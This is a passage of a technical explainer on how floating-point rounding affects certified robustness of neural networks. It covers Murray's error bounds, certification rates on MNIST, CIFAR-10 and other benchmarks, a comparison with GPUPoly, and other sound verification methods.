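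Weight noise can also reveal large cancelling biases if the buyer compares the outputs before and after adding it. If the output weights of Murray's biased MNIST network are around 0.1, noise of one part in a million would shift its scores by about 1. Noise of one part in a billion would shift them by about 0.001, which is easy to miss. Noise doesn't prevent attacks through the input, because an attacker can search for inputs that barely pass on the altered network.

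| Problem | Small tolerance | Float32 and float64 compared on test images | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely certified input, ordinary float32 network | Probably prevents it | Shows that errors are small at the tested images | Doesn't prevent it |
| Large cancelling biases | Supplier can exceed it | Reveals them | Reveals them if the noise is large enough and the buyer compares outputs |
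| Backdoor that the verifier overlooks | No effect | Misses it | Exposes it in about half of all draws |
| Network that reacts to the order of additions | No effect | Can miss it | Not tested |

### When is a tolerance justified?

A tolerance supports a guarantee only if it exceeds a proven bound on the rounding errors. For a Lipschitz certifier, Murray's condition amounts to

τ ≥ E(x) + E(ball)

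where E(x) bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E(ball) bounds it at every point within ε of x. With a larger radius instead of a threshold, L·d has to be at least this sum. A verifier that computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball doesn't need E(x), but the tolerance has to cover any error in the verifier's own arithmetic as well.

In principle, one constant can cover all inputs to a given network. The error bounds in Murray's basic check depend only on the input's length and grow with it. An MNIST image with pixels between 0 and 1 has a length of at most √784 = 28, so a bound calculated for that length holds for every possible image. For most images, this constant would be larger than necessary. Images in one of Murray's handwritten-character datasets are the same size but have a typical length of about 10, so the constant would be nearly three times too large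 for a typical one.

With a proven bound, the buyer doesn't have to trust whoever chose the weights. On the biased networks, for example, Murray's bounds become so large that his check certifies nothing at the standard radii. A tolerance based on measurements or experience does require that trust, so it offers little assurance about a stranger's network. A team that trained its own float32 network and measured errors of around 10⁻⁶ can reasonably use d = 10⁻⁵ when it reports the share of test images certified, provided it describes the tolerance as an estimate.

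The execution environment also has to match the one the bound was derived for. Jia and Rinard note that switching to Winograd's method or to bfloat16 would invalidate a guarantee derived for ordinary dot products or require a new analysis. They suggest that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Szász and colleagues warn that the deployment environment may be partly random, in which case the bound has to hold for every possible order of additions. A certificate that relies on a tolerance should therefore specify the number format, library and convolution method, and the team should recheck the bound whenever one of them changes.

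## What does a proper account of rounding cost?

A safe tolerance requires a proven bound on rounding errors, and Murray derives one for Lipschitz certifiers. The bound is too loose to confirm some certificates that are probably true, so using it means giving those up. For most of the networks he tested, the loss is small.

### Bounding the error layer by layer

The calculation runs from the input to the scores and computes two upper bounds for each layer. The first, r, bounds the length of the exact hidden vector at any point in the ball. The second, D, bounds the distance between the float32 vector and the exact one.

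At the input, r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε, and D₀ = 0 because the network receives its input exactly. A weight matrix W can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, so for a ReLU layer with biases b

r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ · r_(ℓ−1) + ‖b_ℓ‖

D_ℓ = α_ℓ · D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ

The factor α says how much the layer can magnify an error it inherits, and in float32 it is almost exactly ‖W‖. The term β is the error the layer adds. If we leave out the biases and a tiny term for results near zero, it is

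β_ℓ ≈ (n + 1)u · ‖|W_ℓ|‖ · r_(ℓ−1)

where n is the number of inputs to the layer and |W| is the weight matrix with all the minus signs removed. The nu comes from the worst-case bound for a dot product, and the extra u from adding the bias. The signs have to go because two large products can cancel while their rounding errors don't. This makes a real difference: for random weights in a layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs, ‖|W|‖ is about ten times ‖W‖.

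None of this holds if a number overflows, so the program also checks for overflow at each layer. The limits r and D for one layer bound how large the next layer's inputs can get. If inputs that large cannot cause an overflow, the error rule applies to the next layer as well.

In the last layer, the quantity of interest is the margin between two scores. The inherited error passes through the difference of the two rows of weights. The new error depends on the sum of their absolute values, since the machine rounds the two scores separately. Running the whole calculation with r₀ = ‖x‖ gives E(x), the bound on the margin error at x, and running it with r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε gives E(ball). The program issues the certificate if, for every competing class,

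m̂(x) − L·ε − (E(x) + E(ball)) > 0

This is enough because it accounts for all three ways the computed margin can shrink between x and a neighbour x′. The exact margin at x is at most E(x) below the computed margin m̂(x). Moving to x′ lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε, and rounding at x′ puts the computed margin at most E(ball) below the exact one. If m̂(x) is larger than E(x) + L·ε + E(ball), the computed margin at x′ is positive, so the machine gives x′ the same class.

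With a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the slack is 2 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The input passes if the two error bounds are 0.1 and 0.11, but fails if they are 0.3 and 0.31, even if the actual errors are a millionth.

### Tightening the bound with a float64 run

Running the network in float64 before deployment gives a much smaller D for E(x). The new D is the measured distance between the float32 and float64 vectors in the last hidden layer, plus the very small bound on the float64 error.

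The float64 run also lowers the limit r for the rest of the ball, where nobody can measure every point. r is calculated as if each layer stretched its input as far as the matrix allows, but real hidden vectors are usually much shorter. Murray replaces r with the length measured at x, plus the most that a change of size ε could add, plus the float64 error bound. Suppose x has length 10, ε is 0.3 and the first three layers each have norm 2. The original limit after three layers is 8 × 10.3 = 82.4. If the measured length is 12, the new limit is 12 + 8 × 0.3 = 14.4, and the error that the next layer adds shrinks by the same factor of almost six.

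### How many certificates does the check cost?

Murray tested six fully connected ReLU networks in float32. HIGGS is the particle-physics classifier, and the two EMNIST networks recognise handwritten characters. The last three columns give the share of test inputs certified.

| Network | ε | Real arithmetic | Standard check | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
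| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

On MNIST, the standard check loses 24 of 9,574 certificates, and using the measurements reduces the loss to 9. On HIGGS, the standard check loses about 6 percentage points, and the measurements recover four-fifths of that. The losses are much larger on CIFAR-10, at 59% of certificates with the standard check and 29% with the measurements.

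### Why CIFAR-10 loses so many

Murray divides the average rounding allowance, E(x) + E(ball), by the average threshold L·ε. The result is 0.08 for EMNIST-ByClass, 0.17 for a HIGGS network with 512 neurons per layer and 1.09 for CIFAR-10. A typical CIFAR-10 input therefore needs more than twice the margin that real arithmetic would require.

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have the same hidden layers, so network size isn't the cause. Murray points to the length of the input relative to the radius ε. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the threshold grows with ε. For CIFAR-10, the typical image length is 29.2 and the radius is 0.141, a ratio of 207, compared with 35 for EMNIST-ByClass.

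That accounts for a factor of 6, but the allowance is 14 times larger relative to the threshold. Most of the rest probably comes from the first layer, where each CIFAR-10 sum has 3,072 products instead of 784. Without biases, the recurrences above combine into a simple estimate:

(E(x) + E(ball)) / (L·ε) ≈ 2 · (r₀/ε) · [sum over layers of (n + 1)u · ‖|W|‖/‖W‖]

The layers' norms cancel because they magnify the rounding errors and the threshold equally. Replacing the trained weights with random ones gives about 1.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for EMNIST-ByClass, close to what Murray measured. The first layer accounts for more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 figure.

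The estimate also suggests that wide networks will be a problem, since n grows with the width and ‖|W|‖/‖W‖ grows roughly with the square root of the width. Murray trained HIGGS networks of four widths and found that the standard check caused a drop of 0.42 percentage points at 128 neurons per layer and 5.93 at 1,024. The measurements kept the drop to at most 1.4 points at every width. But a single layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, at CIFAR-10's ratio of 207, would add about 2.6 to the estimate, enough to rule out most certificates unless the measurements helped a great deal. This is only a guess, because trained weights aren't random and nobody has tested such networks.

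### Lost certificates are mostly not false ones

A sound check must reject every false certificate, and Murray's check rejects all the false ones he found. These are the 270 at tiny radii and the 598 at standard radii on the networks with large added biases. But it also rejects true certificates that its bounds can't confirm.

On CIFAR-10, 2,722 images lose their certificates under the standard check. Murray searched for false certificates among the images that the real-arithmetic certifier had passed and found none, and by the rough count from certification rates, fewer than one image in 10,000 is at risk. With the measurements, 1,405 of the lost certificates can be proved and restored, so they were already true for the float32 network when the standard check rejected them. The remaining 1,317 have not been proved true or false, but I expect nearly all of them to be true.

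The bound here is tens of thousands of times larger than the errors it covers, because it assumes the worst case in every layer. An allowance of 1.09 times L·ε has the same effect as enlarging the radius by 0.15, while the false certificates on ordinary float32 networks suggest that rounding shifts the radius by about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

A fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ in the radius would lose less than one certificate across the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, but it gives an estimate that relies on the weights being ordinary. The standard check loses 2,895 certificates and gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on that assumption.

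On the biased networks, the check rejects every certificate at the standard radii, although most of them may be true. Rejecting them is still right for a buyer, who learns that rounding could overturn the network's predictions.

### Running time

Most of the work happens once per network, when the program computes the norms ‖W‖ and ‖|W|‖. The computed values must be upper bounds, because an underestimate would make L too small. The usual method, power iteration, isn't safe because it approaches the true norm from below. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above.

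Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is never less than the spectral norm but can be much larger. The program then replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of M's. The square root of the Frobenius norm of MᵀM is a tighter upper bound on the spectral norm of M, and repeating the step tightens it further. For a 100 × 100 identity matrix, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is 10. After 12 rounds the bound is the 4,096th root of 10, or about 1.0006.

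Tobler and colleagues did these calculations in exact fractions, which took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Murray multiplies the matrices in float64 and adds a proven allowance for the rounding. His program takes 5.5 seconds for MNIST and 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10, and on these networks its norms agree with the exact method's to within 4 parts in 100 billion. His laptop was newer, but that can explain only a small part of the speed-up, which is more than 3,000-fold for CIFAR-10.

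After that, the standard check takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and the version with both float64 measurements takes 5 to 16. The extra time is therefore not a serious objection to accounting for rounding, at least for this type of certifier.

### How GPUPoly compares

Rounding can enter bound propagation in more places. GPUPoly, by Müller and colleagues, carries its linear bounds back to the input one layer at a time. Each step is a matrix multiplication in interval arithmetic, so every coefficient is a range instead of a single number. Widening each product to cover the deployed network's rounding makes these ranges wider still.

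When the program sums positive and negative products, the products cancel but the widths of their ranges add up. The ranges can therefore become wide compared with the coefficients, and each later layer widens them further.

Murray ran GPUPoly on his five image networks. GPUPoly works with ℓ∞ distances, so he used a box that fits inside his ℓ2 ball, which is a smaller region to certify. For MNIST, the box's radius was 0.0107. The figures below are verified robust accuracies, which count an image only if it is certified and the network classifies it correctly.

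| Network | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 mode | GPUPoly, generous version | Murray, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% | 96.73% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% | 17.49% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% | 3.00% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46% | 0.00% | 52.13% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54% | 0.00% | 0.69% | 70.06% |

In its float32 mode, GPUPoly certifies almost nothing on four of the five networks, partly because this mode also does its own calculations in float32, and the rounding in those calculations widens the ranges. To separate the two effects, Murray built the generous version, which calculates in float64 but widens each product by the float32 rounding error.

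This version doesn't fully allow for float32 rounding in the network's additions or for rounding the input to float32. Its certificates are therefore not guaranteed to hold for a float32 network, and its figures are best read as an upper limit on what this way of accounting for rounding could certify. Even so, it loses most of its real-arithmetic certificates on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-Balanced.

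Murray wrote one of the two programs in this comparison, and the networks come from a training method designed for Lipschitz certifiers. That may well explain why GPUPoly starts from only 49% on Fashion-MNIST. It explains the fall from 49% to 17% less well, because both columns use the same network. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly does better than the other program in real arithmetic but much worse after accounting for float32 rounding.

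GPUPoly was also slower, taking 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU for the generous version. But it handles convolutional and residual networks, which Murray's program doesn't. Müller and colleagues report that a proof for a 34-layer residual network with a million neurons took about 34.5 milliseconds.

The number format matters more than the choice of program. In float64, both programs certify the same inputs as they would in real arithmetic, so accounting for rounding loses no certificates. In float16, neither certifies any inputs. By the estimate above, the first layer of EMNIST-ByClass alone would need an allowance of more than 250 times L·ε. With GPUPoly's generous version set to float16, the bounds on three of the five networks were too wide to establish the class of any unaltered image.

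### Other sound methods

Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that users who wanted results that were sound for floating-point arithmetic had few choices. Other than GPUPoly and Murray's check, the
 options are still limited in what they can verify.

Mixed-integer programming can allow for rounding too. Yang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. According to Murray, they tested their method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of his.

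Another route is to write the network as a C program and give it to a general-purpose program verifier. These tools analyze each floating-point operation in the order the program performs it, so in principle the proof covers exactly what the code computes. They can also catch effects that do not appear in real arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and slightly less, about 0.93749994, for an input of 15.000003.

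In practice the tools can't yet do the job. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were correct on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. So about one verdict in five was wrong, a far higher rate than anyone has found for certificates that ignore rounding on ordinary float32 networks. The tools also couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. They have improved, though not steadily.

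The certifier of Tobler and colleagues uses exact fractions, which removes only the certifier's own rounding. It issues almost as many certificates as the unverified program it replaces (at most 0.3 percentage points fewer). Its results are the real-arithmetic figures for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the first table.

Quantised networks avoid part of the problem, since adding integers gives the same result in any order unless a sum overflows. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, translate the network's exact bit-level behaviour into a mixed-integer program, for processors that support only integer arithmetic. Such a proof covers the quantised network as it runs, including rounding, but not the float32 original.

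### What the guarantee still assumes

Murray's guarantee holds for machines that round every operation to the nearest number in the stated format. The additions can come in any order, but the guarantee does not cover fused routines or methods such as Winograd's.

The activation function must be computed without rounding, which allows ReLU, absolute value and a few others but excludes sigmoid and tanh. Residual connections and separate batch normalisation would each need an extra error term. Murray expects the existing theory to cover convolutions, given upper bounds on their norms, but his program handles only fully connected layers.

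A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, starting from standard facts about matrix norms. Nobody has verified the program that issues the certificates, about 2,000 lines of Python that Murray produced with generative AI. The program reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on their three networks, which is good evidence that the real-arithmetic part is correct. For the rounding part, Murray relies on an audit of the code and on the program's rejection of every known false certificate. An error in the rounding part could allow the kind of false certificate it is meant to prevent.

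The networks are also small and, for CIFAR-10, not very accurate. Murray's CIFAR-10 network classifies 57.74% of the test images correctly. Tobler and colleagues cite more advanced networks that reach a verified robust accuracy of 78.1% at the same radius, though with a certifier that ignores rounding. Nobody has measured how many of those certificates would pass a sound check in float32.
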